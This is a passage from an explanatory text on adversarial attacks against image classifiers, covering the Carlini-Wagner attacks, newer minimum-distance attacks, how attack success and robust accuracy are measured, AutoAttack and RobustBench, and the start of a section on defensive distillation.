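The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 and the pixel is valid for any $w_i$. Setting $w_i = 0$ gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, $w_i = 2$ gives 0.98 and $w_i = -1$ gives 0.12. The slope becomes small near black and white but never reaches zero. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$, so the implementation adjusts the scaling slightly.

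### The search from start to finish

With squared $L_2$ distance, the quantity to minimise over $w$ is

$$\Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a first value of $c$.
2. Minimise the expression above for a fixed number of steps, and keep the closest picture that receives the target label.
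3. If the attack succeeded, try a smaller $c$. If it failed, try a larger one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, halving the interval between the largest $c$ known to fail and the smallest known to work.
5. Round the best picture to whole brightness levels and check that it still has the target label.

For step 2, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good pictures but took much longer. With Adam, 1,000 steps were enough to come within 5% of the optimum in 92% of runs.

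The attack can also start from several random points, as PGD does, in case one run gets stuck. Carlini and Wagner drew these points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Rounding matters more here than for FGSM. The search treats brightness as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores it in whole levels. An FGSM change of 0.1 is about 25 levels, and rounding rarely undoes it. The Carlini-Wagner attack often finds much smaller changes, and rounding can push the picture back across the boundary. When that happens, the attack tries changing one pixel value at a time until the target label returns. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, and their reported success rates are for the rounded pictures. Unlike the famous panda example, these pictures can be stored in an ordinary image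 file.

### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for $f$, including the logit gap, with each of the three ways of handling the pixel limits, on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each combination, they searched for $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps. The table gives the average case, in which the target is a random wrong class. Each entry is the mean distance, with the success rate in brackets.

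| Objective | Change of variables | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$: largest other probability minus the target's, floored at 0 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$: smooth version of $f_2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$: 0.5 minus the target's probability, floored at 0 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
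| $f_5$: another logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| $f_6$: largest other logit minus the target's, floored at 0 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$: smooth version of $f_6$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes objectives that often fail look better than they are. Under the change of variables, $f_2$ has the lowest mean in its column, but it failed on 56% of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, the logit gap $f_6$ needed the smallest changes, and cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had used most, needed the largest. The order was the same on CIFAR-10.

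The choice of objective mattered far more than the method of keeping pixel values in range. For $f_6$, projection gave a slightly smaller mean distortion than the tanh change of variables (3.41 against 3.47), so the main reason to use tanh is that it works with any optimiser.

The table for this experiment probably contains squared $L_2$ distances, although Carlini and Wagner label them as $L_2$ distances. Their finished $L_2$ attack averages 1.76 on MNIST, and the square of 1.76 is 3.1. If the figures are squared, cross-entropy needed changes about 12% larger in $L_2$ distance than the logit gap did, not 25%. The formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ also seem to be misprinted. As written, minimising $f_1$ would drive the picture away from the target, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it is unclear how the two functions differed in the code.

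### Why one value of c suits logits

During a run, $c$ stays fixed while the image moves from the original to the decision boundary. For one value to work all the way, the gradient of $f$ has to stay roughly proportional to the gradient of the distance term. Carlini and Wagner had found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along this path, so the slope of the logit gap is fairly steady. The softmax turns this linear rise into an S-shaped probability curve that is nearly flat at first and steep around the boundary.

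Suppose the target trails the leading class by 14 logits at the original picture, and the gap closes at a constant rate on the way to the boundary. The target's probability rises from about 0.0000008 to 0.5, and it rises about 300,000 times faster at the boundary than at the start. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, where the distance term has little effect, while a value that suits the end is too small to move the search away from the original picture. Carlini and Wagner tested this by allowing values of $c$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. For $f_4$, which depends directly on the target's probability, the average value was $10^6$.

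Carlini and Wagner explained the weakness of cross-entropy in the same way, and reported an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original picture and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. This explanation is harder to accept if the loss is for the target class, because when the target's probability is near zero, its bracketed term in the pixel gradient is near −1, so the gradient should be large from the start. A large initial gradient would also help explain why cross-entropy always succeeded while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ often failed.

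### The L0 attack: freezing pixels one at a time

The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner got round this by elimination. Their $L_0$ attack starts with every pixel free to change and repeats these steps:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack, changing only the free pixels. Call the resulting change $\delta$.
2. Compute $g$, the gradient of $f$ at the altered picture.
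3. For each free pixel, multiply $g_i$ by $\delta_i$ to estimate how much that pixel's change contributed to lowering $f$.
4. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value.

When the $L_2$ attack can no longer succeed, the last successful picture is the answer.

The product in step 3 reflects both how much a pixel changed and how strongly the network responds to it. Suppose one pixel changed by 0.01 with a slope of −30, and another by −0.02 with a slope of 5. The first changed less but lowered $f$ by about 0.3, while the second lowered it by only 0.1, so the attack freezes the second. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of freezing whichever pixel had changed least, but it changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

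Each round needs its own $c$, so the attack starts at a low value such as $10^{-4}$ and doubles it until the $L_2$ attack succeeds or $c$ passes a limit such as $10^{10}$. Each round also starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. This warm start makes the $L_0$ attack about as fast as a single $L_2$ run on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it is much slower on ImageNet. The procedure cannot remove another pixel from the final set, but a different set might be smaller.

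The main earlier $L_0$ attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and greedily adding those predicted from the gradient to help most. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a newer attack on a fixed number of pixels, gives a reason to expect removing pixels to be easier than adding them. The contribution of a pixel that has already changed is often a far more reliable guide than the predicted gain from changing a new one.

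### The L∞ attack: a shrinking threshold

The gradient of the $L_\infty$ distance is a poor guide for the search because it depends only on the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term reduces only the first change, so the next step may leave them at 0.49 and 0.50. The step after that reverses them again, and the search makes almost no progress.

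Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

This reduces all the large changes together. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever a round ends with every change below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from its current solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below the threshold. The attack chooses $c$ by doubling, as the $L_0$ attack does, and takes about as long as a single $L_2$ run.

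### Cost

FGSM needs one gradient per picture, while the attacks in the comparison of objectives used 200,000 (20 rounds of 10,000 steps). Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact run times because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of pictures at once. They roughly estimated that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks usually take 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, including FGSM, and about 10 times as long as the basic iterative method. The FGSM in this estimate searched over many values of $\varepsilon$, which makes the difference in run time smaller. No attack took more than a few minutes per picture.

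A delay of a few minutes is a serious obstacle for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch of training pictures, but not for somebody who wants to fool a classifier once. Fox and colleagues still describe the Carlini-Wagner attack as generally stronger than FGSM, more computationally demanding, and a common benchmark for defences.

### Newer minimum-distance attacks

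Several newer attacks find equally small or smaller $L_2$ changes with much less computation, many of them without using $c$. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN, 2019) takes a gradient step to update the direction of the change, then separately sets its length by rescaling it to a current radius, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN, 2021) extends the idea to the other distances. ALMA (2021) keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during the search, so it doesn't need a separate run for each value.

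*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) presents an attack of the same name that builds on DeepFool. DeepFool, an older attack, treats the network as linear around the current picture, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. It is very fast, but it often goes slightly too far and approaches the boundary at a slant. The shortest route meets the boundary at a right angle, so SuperDeepFool adds a correction that turns the change to the picture towards that angle, then repeats both the DeepFool steps and the correction. The table gives the paper's own measurements on ordinarily trained networks.

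| Attack | CIFAR-10: median $L_2$ | Gradients | ImageNet: median $L_2$ | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10 the distances are close and the main difference is speed. On ImageNet SuperDeepFool also more than halved the distance.

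*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all under the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest change any attack found on every picture. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best implementation of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack scored 96%, against 98.9% for the two leaders, ALMA and a targeted form of APGD (an automatically tuned version of PGD). The limit put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because most implementations use 10,000 steps for each value of $c$ by default and had to use far fewer in this test.

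The $L_\infty$ attack did much worse. Across five CIFAR-10 networks, its weaker implementation averaged 62.5%, about the same as FGSM, while the targeted form of APGD reached 97.6%. Five implementations of the $L_2$ attack scored from 65% to 96% on the same undefended network, so a defence that withstands "the Carlini-Wagner attack" may only have been tested against a weak implementation.

The leading $L_0$ attack in AttackBench was σ-zero (2025), which replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient. It averaged 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. AttackBench did not include the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack, so it does not compare the two directly. Other sparse attacks have followed. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also smooths the count and can change pixels in groups. *A modified exact penalty approach for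 general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) returns to using a penalty in place of the label constraint. It needed to change about 11 pixels per image on average in a test on 100 MNIST digits, but this number is not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's because the test used a different network.

By 2026 researchers could leave the Carlini-Wagner attack out of a thorough evaluation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) searched seven other minimum-distance attacks for the combinations that give the smallest changes for a given amount of computation. For $L_2$ they chose ALMA, a related method called PDGD, and APGD-min, their own conversion of APGD to the minimum-distance problem. For $L_0$ they relied mostly on σ-zero, and for $L_\infty$ they spent most of the computation on APGD-min and PDPGD, a relative of PDGD. Each run used at most 1,000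 passes through the network.

The Carlini-Wagner attack can also fail on most pictures. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried it on an MNIST network trained to resist attack, and it fooled the network on only 4.63% of pictures, using 90,000 gradient computations for each. Two other attacks succeeded on every picture: SuperDeepFool with about 52 gradient computations each and a median distance of 1.37, and ALMA with 1,000 and a median distance of 1.26. Testing with the Carlini-Wagner attack alone would therefore have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

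## How attack success is measured, and results on undefended networks

A low success rate can come from a weak attack instead of a strong network, as it did for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the robustly trained MNIST network. Papers also differ in how they define success, which images they include and which wrong class the attack targets, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

### Three measures on ten pictures

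For each picture, let $d$ be the size of the smallest change an attack used to produce an adversarial example. If the attack never succeeded, $d$ is infinite. If the network gets the unaltered picture wrong, $d$ is 0. Three common measures are calculated from these distances.

The attack success rate at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of pictures with $d \leq \varepsilon$. Robust accuracy, $\rho(\varepsilon)$, is the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly when the attacker has that budget, meaning those with $d > \varepsilon$. The mean smallest distance is the average of $d$ and does not depend on a budget.

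FGSM and PGD run at a fixed perturbation budget and show only whether the attack succeeds within it. To estimate the smallest distance at which such attacks succeed, Cinà and colleagues ran them repeatedly with different budgets. For $L_\infty$, they started at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and doubled the budget after a failure or halved it after a success until they had one budget that failed and one that succeeded. They then repeatedly halved the interval between the two.

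Suppose two attacks produce the following $L_\infty$ distances on ten pictures. (The numbers are invented.)

| Picture | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.06 | failed |
| 6 | 0.09 | failed |
| 7 | 0.12 | failed |
| 8 | 0.15 | failed |
| 9 | 0.16 | failed |
| 10 | already wrong | already wrong |

The three measures come out like this:

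| Measure | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 0.1, pictures 1–9 | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, all ten pictures | 30% | 50% |
| Mean distance over successes, pictures 1–9 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The weak attack did worse on all nine pictures but has the smaller mean, because its mean leaves out the five hard pictures it failed on. On pictures 1 to 4, where both attacks succeeded, the strong attack's mean is 0.035 and the weak attack's is 0.06. Comparing means over successes is therefore only useful when the attacks succeed on the same pictures. The median is safer if failures count as infinitely far away. The strong attack's median over the nine pictures is 0.06, and the weak attack's is infinite because it failed on more than half of them.

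Robust accuracy and mean distance are more closely related than they look. If we plot robust accuracy against the budget, the curve starts at the clean accuracy (90% here) and drops by ten percentage points at each picture's $d$. With $N$ pictures, the area under it is

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i$$

which is the mean distance with picture 10 counted as zero. For the strong attack that is 0.072. The weak attack's curve never falls to zero, so its area is infinite.

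Cinà and colleagues score attacks by the area under this curve. They measure it up to the smallest budget at which the best results from all attacks leave no picture correctly classified, which is 0.16 in the example. The weak attack's area is 0.104, while an attack that never succeeded would have an area of 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. The weak attack therefore removes 0.040 and the strong attack removes 0.072, so the weak attack scores 0.040 / 0.072, or 56%.

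On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM happened to score almost the same, 56.2%, while the targeted form of APGD scored 99.5%. With an unlimited budget, FGSM fooled the network on 99.8% of pictures, but its adversarial examples were usually much further from the original pictures than necessary.

### Pictures the network already gets wrong

The network misclassifies picture 10 without an attack. The strong attack's success rate is 67% if this picture is left out and 70% if it is counted as a success. The gap is small here because the network is accurate, and it widens as accuracy falls.

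Robust accuracy always counts pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack as errors. It equals the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified pictures that survive the attack, so in the example it is 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.3. Robust accuracy can therefore be low because the attack is effective or because the network was already poor. Some researchers divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy to separate the two causes.

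Carlini and Wagner used both conventions. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the first 1,000 test pictures, whether or not the network classified them correctly. For ImageNet they attacked 1,000 pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly, because including its errors would have made the easiest attacks look better than they were. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so, as they point out, the easiest attack needs no change for 20% of pictures. Their mean $L_2$ distance for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 is 0.17. If a fifth of the pictures needed no change, the mean over the rest was about 0.21.

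### Easy, random and hard targets

A targeted attack on a ten-class network has nine possible wrong classes, and they can differ a lot in difficulty. On MNIST, turning a 7 into a 6 was so hard that it was one of the few $L_2$ attacks with a visible result. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three cases:

- *Best case*: attack every wrong class and keep the easiest.
- *Average case*: choose one wrong class at random.
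- *Worst case*: attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. Attacking all 999 wrong classes for ImageNet would have taken too long, so Carlini and Wagner estimated the best and worst cases from 100 classes chosen at random. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way to find the best case.

An attack's success rate depends strongly on how the target class is chosen. For example, an attack that could reach four of the nine wrong classes on every picture would succeed on 100% of pictures in the best case, where reaching any one class is enough, and on 44% in the average case. In the worst case it would succeed on none, because the hardest class is always out of reach.

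### What a failed attack shows

Let $r$ be the true distance from a picture to its nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at distance $d$ proves that $r \leq d$, because anyone can check that the altered picture fools the classifier. A failed attack does not prove that $r$ exceeds the attack's budget, because the search may have missed an adversarial example within it. In the ten-picture example, the strong attack finds an adversarial example for picture 7 at distance 0.12, but there could be a closer one at 0.03.

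Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. If someone proves this at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one of the three pictures that survived the strong attack, the true robust accuracy lies between 10% (the proof) and 30% (the attack).

Proofs of robustness are sound but difficult, and Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that every attempt until then had needed approximations. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) still found that provable defences could not match the measured robustness of adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when perturbations were large. Most published robustness figures therefore come from attacks and are upper bounds, so a careless evaluation makes a defence look more robust than it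 is.

An attack can score 0% because it needs too much computation to run. Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA, an older $L_0$ attack, as failing on every ImageNet picture. JSMA looks for pairs of colour values to change together, and an Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so each step would have meant searching about $2^{36}$ pairs. Their own $L_0$ attack succeeded on all the same pictures. JSMA's 0% is therefore not a measure of Inception's robustness.

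### Carlini and Wagner's comparison

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in this comparison were small, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output. Carlini and Wagner copied the design and training settings from the defensive distillation paper so that they could later compare defended and undefended versions. The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. The CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, well below the 95% that the best networks of the time reached, and it had overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images. Inception v3 was pretrained and had a much more modern design.

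For FGSM and the basic iterative method, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked. They counted an attack as successful if it reached the target class at any distance, so no distance limit applies to the success rates below. Each entry is the mean $L_\infty$ distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Network | Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
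|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
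| Inception v3 | FGSM | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Inception v3 | Basic iterative | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Inception v3 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

(For Inception v3, the original column headings are "untargeted" and "least likely" instead of best and worst case.)

On Inception v3, FGSM succeeds on every picture in the untargeted column but on only 2% in the next column, where it must produce a given target label. The difference comes from how FGSM searches. For a given picture and target, it computes one pattern of signs, and changing $\varepsilon$ only moves the picture along a straight line in that direction. If the line never enters the region where the network assigns the target label, the attack fails at every $\varepsilon$. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct class, so any of the 999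 wrong classes counts as a success.

The success rates fit this account. If FGSM reaches a random target 2% of the time, it can reach about 20 of the 999 wrong classes on an average picture, and the best case requires only one. On MNIST, a 42% rate corresponds to about four of the nine wrong classes. That is enough for 100% success in the best case, but the worst case requires all nine, which FGSM never achieved.

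The untargeted column also doesn't separate good attacks from bad ones well, because all three attacks have a mean of 0.004. That is one brightness level (1/255 = 0.0039), the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, so a better attack could not get a lower mean. With random targets, FGSM's mean is ten times the Carlini-Wagner attack's, even though it includes only the 2% of pictures on which FGSM succeeded.

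The improvement over the basic iterative method is much smaller. Under $L_\infty$, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average-case distances are 16% smaller on MNIST and 7% smaller on CIFAR-10. In the best case on CIFAR-10, the iterative method's mean distance was smaller (0.0078 against 0.0092), an exception to the paper's statement that the new attacks are "never worse". Elsewhere, Carlini and Wagner describe their $L_\infty$ distances as comparable to those in earlier work and emphasise the higher success rate.

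Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label they liked by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes each pixel by one brightness level. But the mean distortion was about one and a half levels (0.006) in the average case and about two and a half in the worst case, so one level cannot have been enough for every picture and target. It does seem to have been enough for nearly all pictures in the untargeted case.

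The gains were larger under the other two distances. DeepFool, which is untargeted, belongs next to the best case:

| Distance and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$, DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| $L_2$, Carlini-Wagner, best case | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| $L_2$, Carlini-Wagner, average case | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| $L_0$, JSMA on the logits, average case | 56 | 58 | not run |
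| $L_0$, Carlini-Wagner, average case | 16 | 13 | 410 |

All the attacks that ran succeeded on 100% of pictures in these cases, so the means are directly comparable between attacks, but not between networks, because the pictures differ in size. Dividing the average-case $L_2$ distance by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a typical change per colour value of 16 brightness levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and about half a level on Inception v3. Pictures store only whole levels, but changing a bit more than a fifth of the values by one level and leaving the rest alone gives a typical change of about half a level.

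Carlini and Wagner conclude that their attacks get better as the task gets harder, while earlier attacks get worse. The $L_0$ results only partly support this. With a random target, the attack had to change 2% of the pixels on MNIST but only 0.5% on Inception v3, the harder task. In the worst case, it had to change 4% on MNIST and 6% on Inception v3 (5,200 pixels out of 89,401).

A stronger attack can also change what people believe a network has learned. Earlier researchers had started JSMA from an all-black picture and made an MNIST network read it as each digit in turn. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, people could recognise the target digit in the result, which might suggest that the network needed to see something like a digit. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. (Their network read the untouched black picture as a 1 and an all-white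 one as an 8.)

### AutoAttack

By 2020, many published defences had failed soon after they appeared. Croce and Hein blamed the evaluations, most of which relied on PGD or weaker attacks such as FGSM. PGD has a fixed step size that the evaluator must choose well, and it usually maximises cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs the same way on every network without tuning.

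A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so even a mediocre attack can be useful. In the ten-picture example, the strong attack leaves pictures 7, 8 and 9 correctly classified at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Suppose another attack succeeds only on pictures 8 and 9. Used alone, it would give a robust accuracy of 70%, but adding it to the strong attack lowers robust accuracy from 30% to 10%.

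Two of the four attacks are forms of APGD, which chooses its own step size:

1. Start with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range.
2. At each step, follow the gradient, add part of the previous movement, and project the picture back into the budget.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.
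4. After each halving, continue from the best picture found so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then refines the most promising picture.

One form of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a picture with correct class $y$, its untargeted version is

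$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top line is the logit gap from the Carlini-Wagner attack. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 turns the gap of 3 into 300, but the loss stays at −3/4, so a network cannot weaken the attack simply by having large logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss against nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10.

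Of the remaining two attacks, FAB is white-box and looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, instead of working within a budget. Square Attack is black-box. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed where the gradient is useless.

Croce and Hein tested how much the new step rule and the loss each contributed, using 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. The strongest fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the logit gap. APGD left 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit gap and 48.5% with DLR. Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step rule, much as the choice of objective had mattered most in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Some individual networks showed much larger differences between losses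 than the averages do. On one, the logit gap left robust accuracy 21 percentage points higher than DLR did.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In nearly every case, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

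### RobustBench

A shared attack makes a shared ranking possible. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 networks in its four tracks:

| Track | Budget | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 38 |
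| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 4/255 | 30 |

The leaderboard also records each network's clean accuracy, its architecture and whether its training used extra data. This helps prevent some misleading comparisons, such as mistaking the effect of extra training data for a better defence. Cinà and colleagues object that a single budget per track is arbitrary. The ranking of two networks can reverse at another budget, and only the full curve of robust accuracy against budget would show this.

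AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, may still do better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard therefore lists each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

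### Recent networks without a defence

Ordinarily trained networks have become much more accurate since 2016, but they still don't withstand a good attack. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports undefended accuracies of 25.8% and 18.3% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about two and a half brightness levels, and 0.0% under AutoAttack. By contrast, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.2% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 4/255.

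Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) report the broadest recent measurements in *Beyond Accuracy*, which covers 326 ImageNet models. They attacked each model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, divided the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. As a check, they repeated the comparisons with AutoAttack. The table shows the average share of clean accuracy that each group of models kept.

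| Group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 convolutional networks, trained on the standard ImageNet set | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 19 convolutional networks, ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same 19 designs, A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 11 mixed models, ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 11 adversarially trained counterparts | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A share of 0.03 means that a network with 80% clean accuracy kept about 2.4% accuracy under attack. The AutoAttack column probably uses a smaller budget than the FGSM and PGD column. The adversarially trained models kept more accuracy under AutoAttack, which should not happen at an equal budget because AutoAttack contains two improved forms of PGD. If so, the near-total failure of the undefended networks is more striking.

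Hesse and colleagues preferred FGSM and PGD for their main results because nearly every undefended model scored below 0.1 under AutoAttack, which left little to compare. This choice is reasonable for ranking undefended models, but it makes the scores unreliable as estimates of robustness.

The A1 networks show how unreliable FGSM and PGD are as tests of robustness. A1 is a 600-epoch training recipe meant to raise ordinary accuracy without using adversarial examples. Under FGSM and PGD, it appears to make networks about four times as robust. A ResNet-34 scored 0.03 with ordinary training and 0.47 with A1. A ResNet-50 trained with A1 kept 0.55 of its accuracy, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept only 0.36, so judged by these two attacks, the undefended network would seem more robust. Under AutoAttack, the A1 group's average fell to 0.05, barely above the 0.03 of the same designs with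 ordinary training.

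## Defensive distillation and the evidence for it

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted distillation, a method for compressing large networks, to defend against adversarial attacks. They reported that it stopped nearly every attack they tried on handwritten digits. The small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked came from this paper.

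### Distillation as compression

A large network, or the average of several networks, is often more accurate than a small one but takes too much computation to run for many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed training the large model and then training a small one to reproduce its class probabilities. These probabilities, called soft labels, replace the single correct class as the training target.

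Soft labels contain information that ordinary ("hard") labels leave out. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture labelled "cat" to which the large model assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The small model can learn from these numbers that the animal looks more like a fox than a rabbit.

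However, an accurate network often assigns almost all the probability to one class, leaving tiny probabilities for the others. On MNIST, a network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The difference is informative, but numbers this small hardly affect the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the softmax temperature $T$, which makes the probabilities more even.

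On MNIST, their large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its low starting score for that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about them only through the soft labels of other digits.

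### What temperature does

With a temperature, the softmax becomes

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for a picture are 8, 4, 2 and 0. Dividing them by the temperature $T = 20$ gives softmax inputs of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
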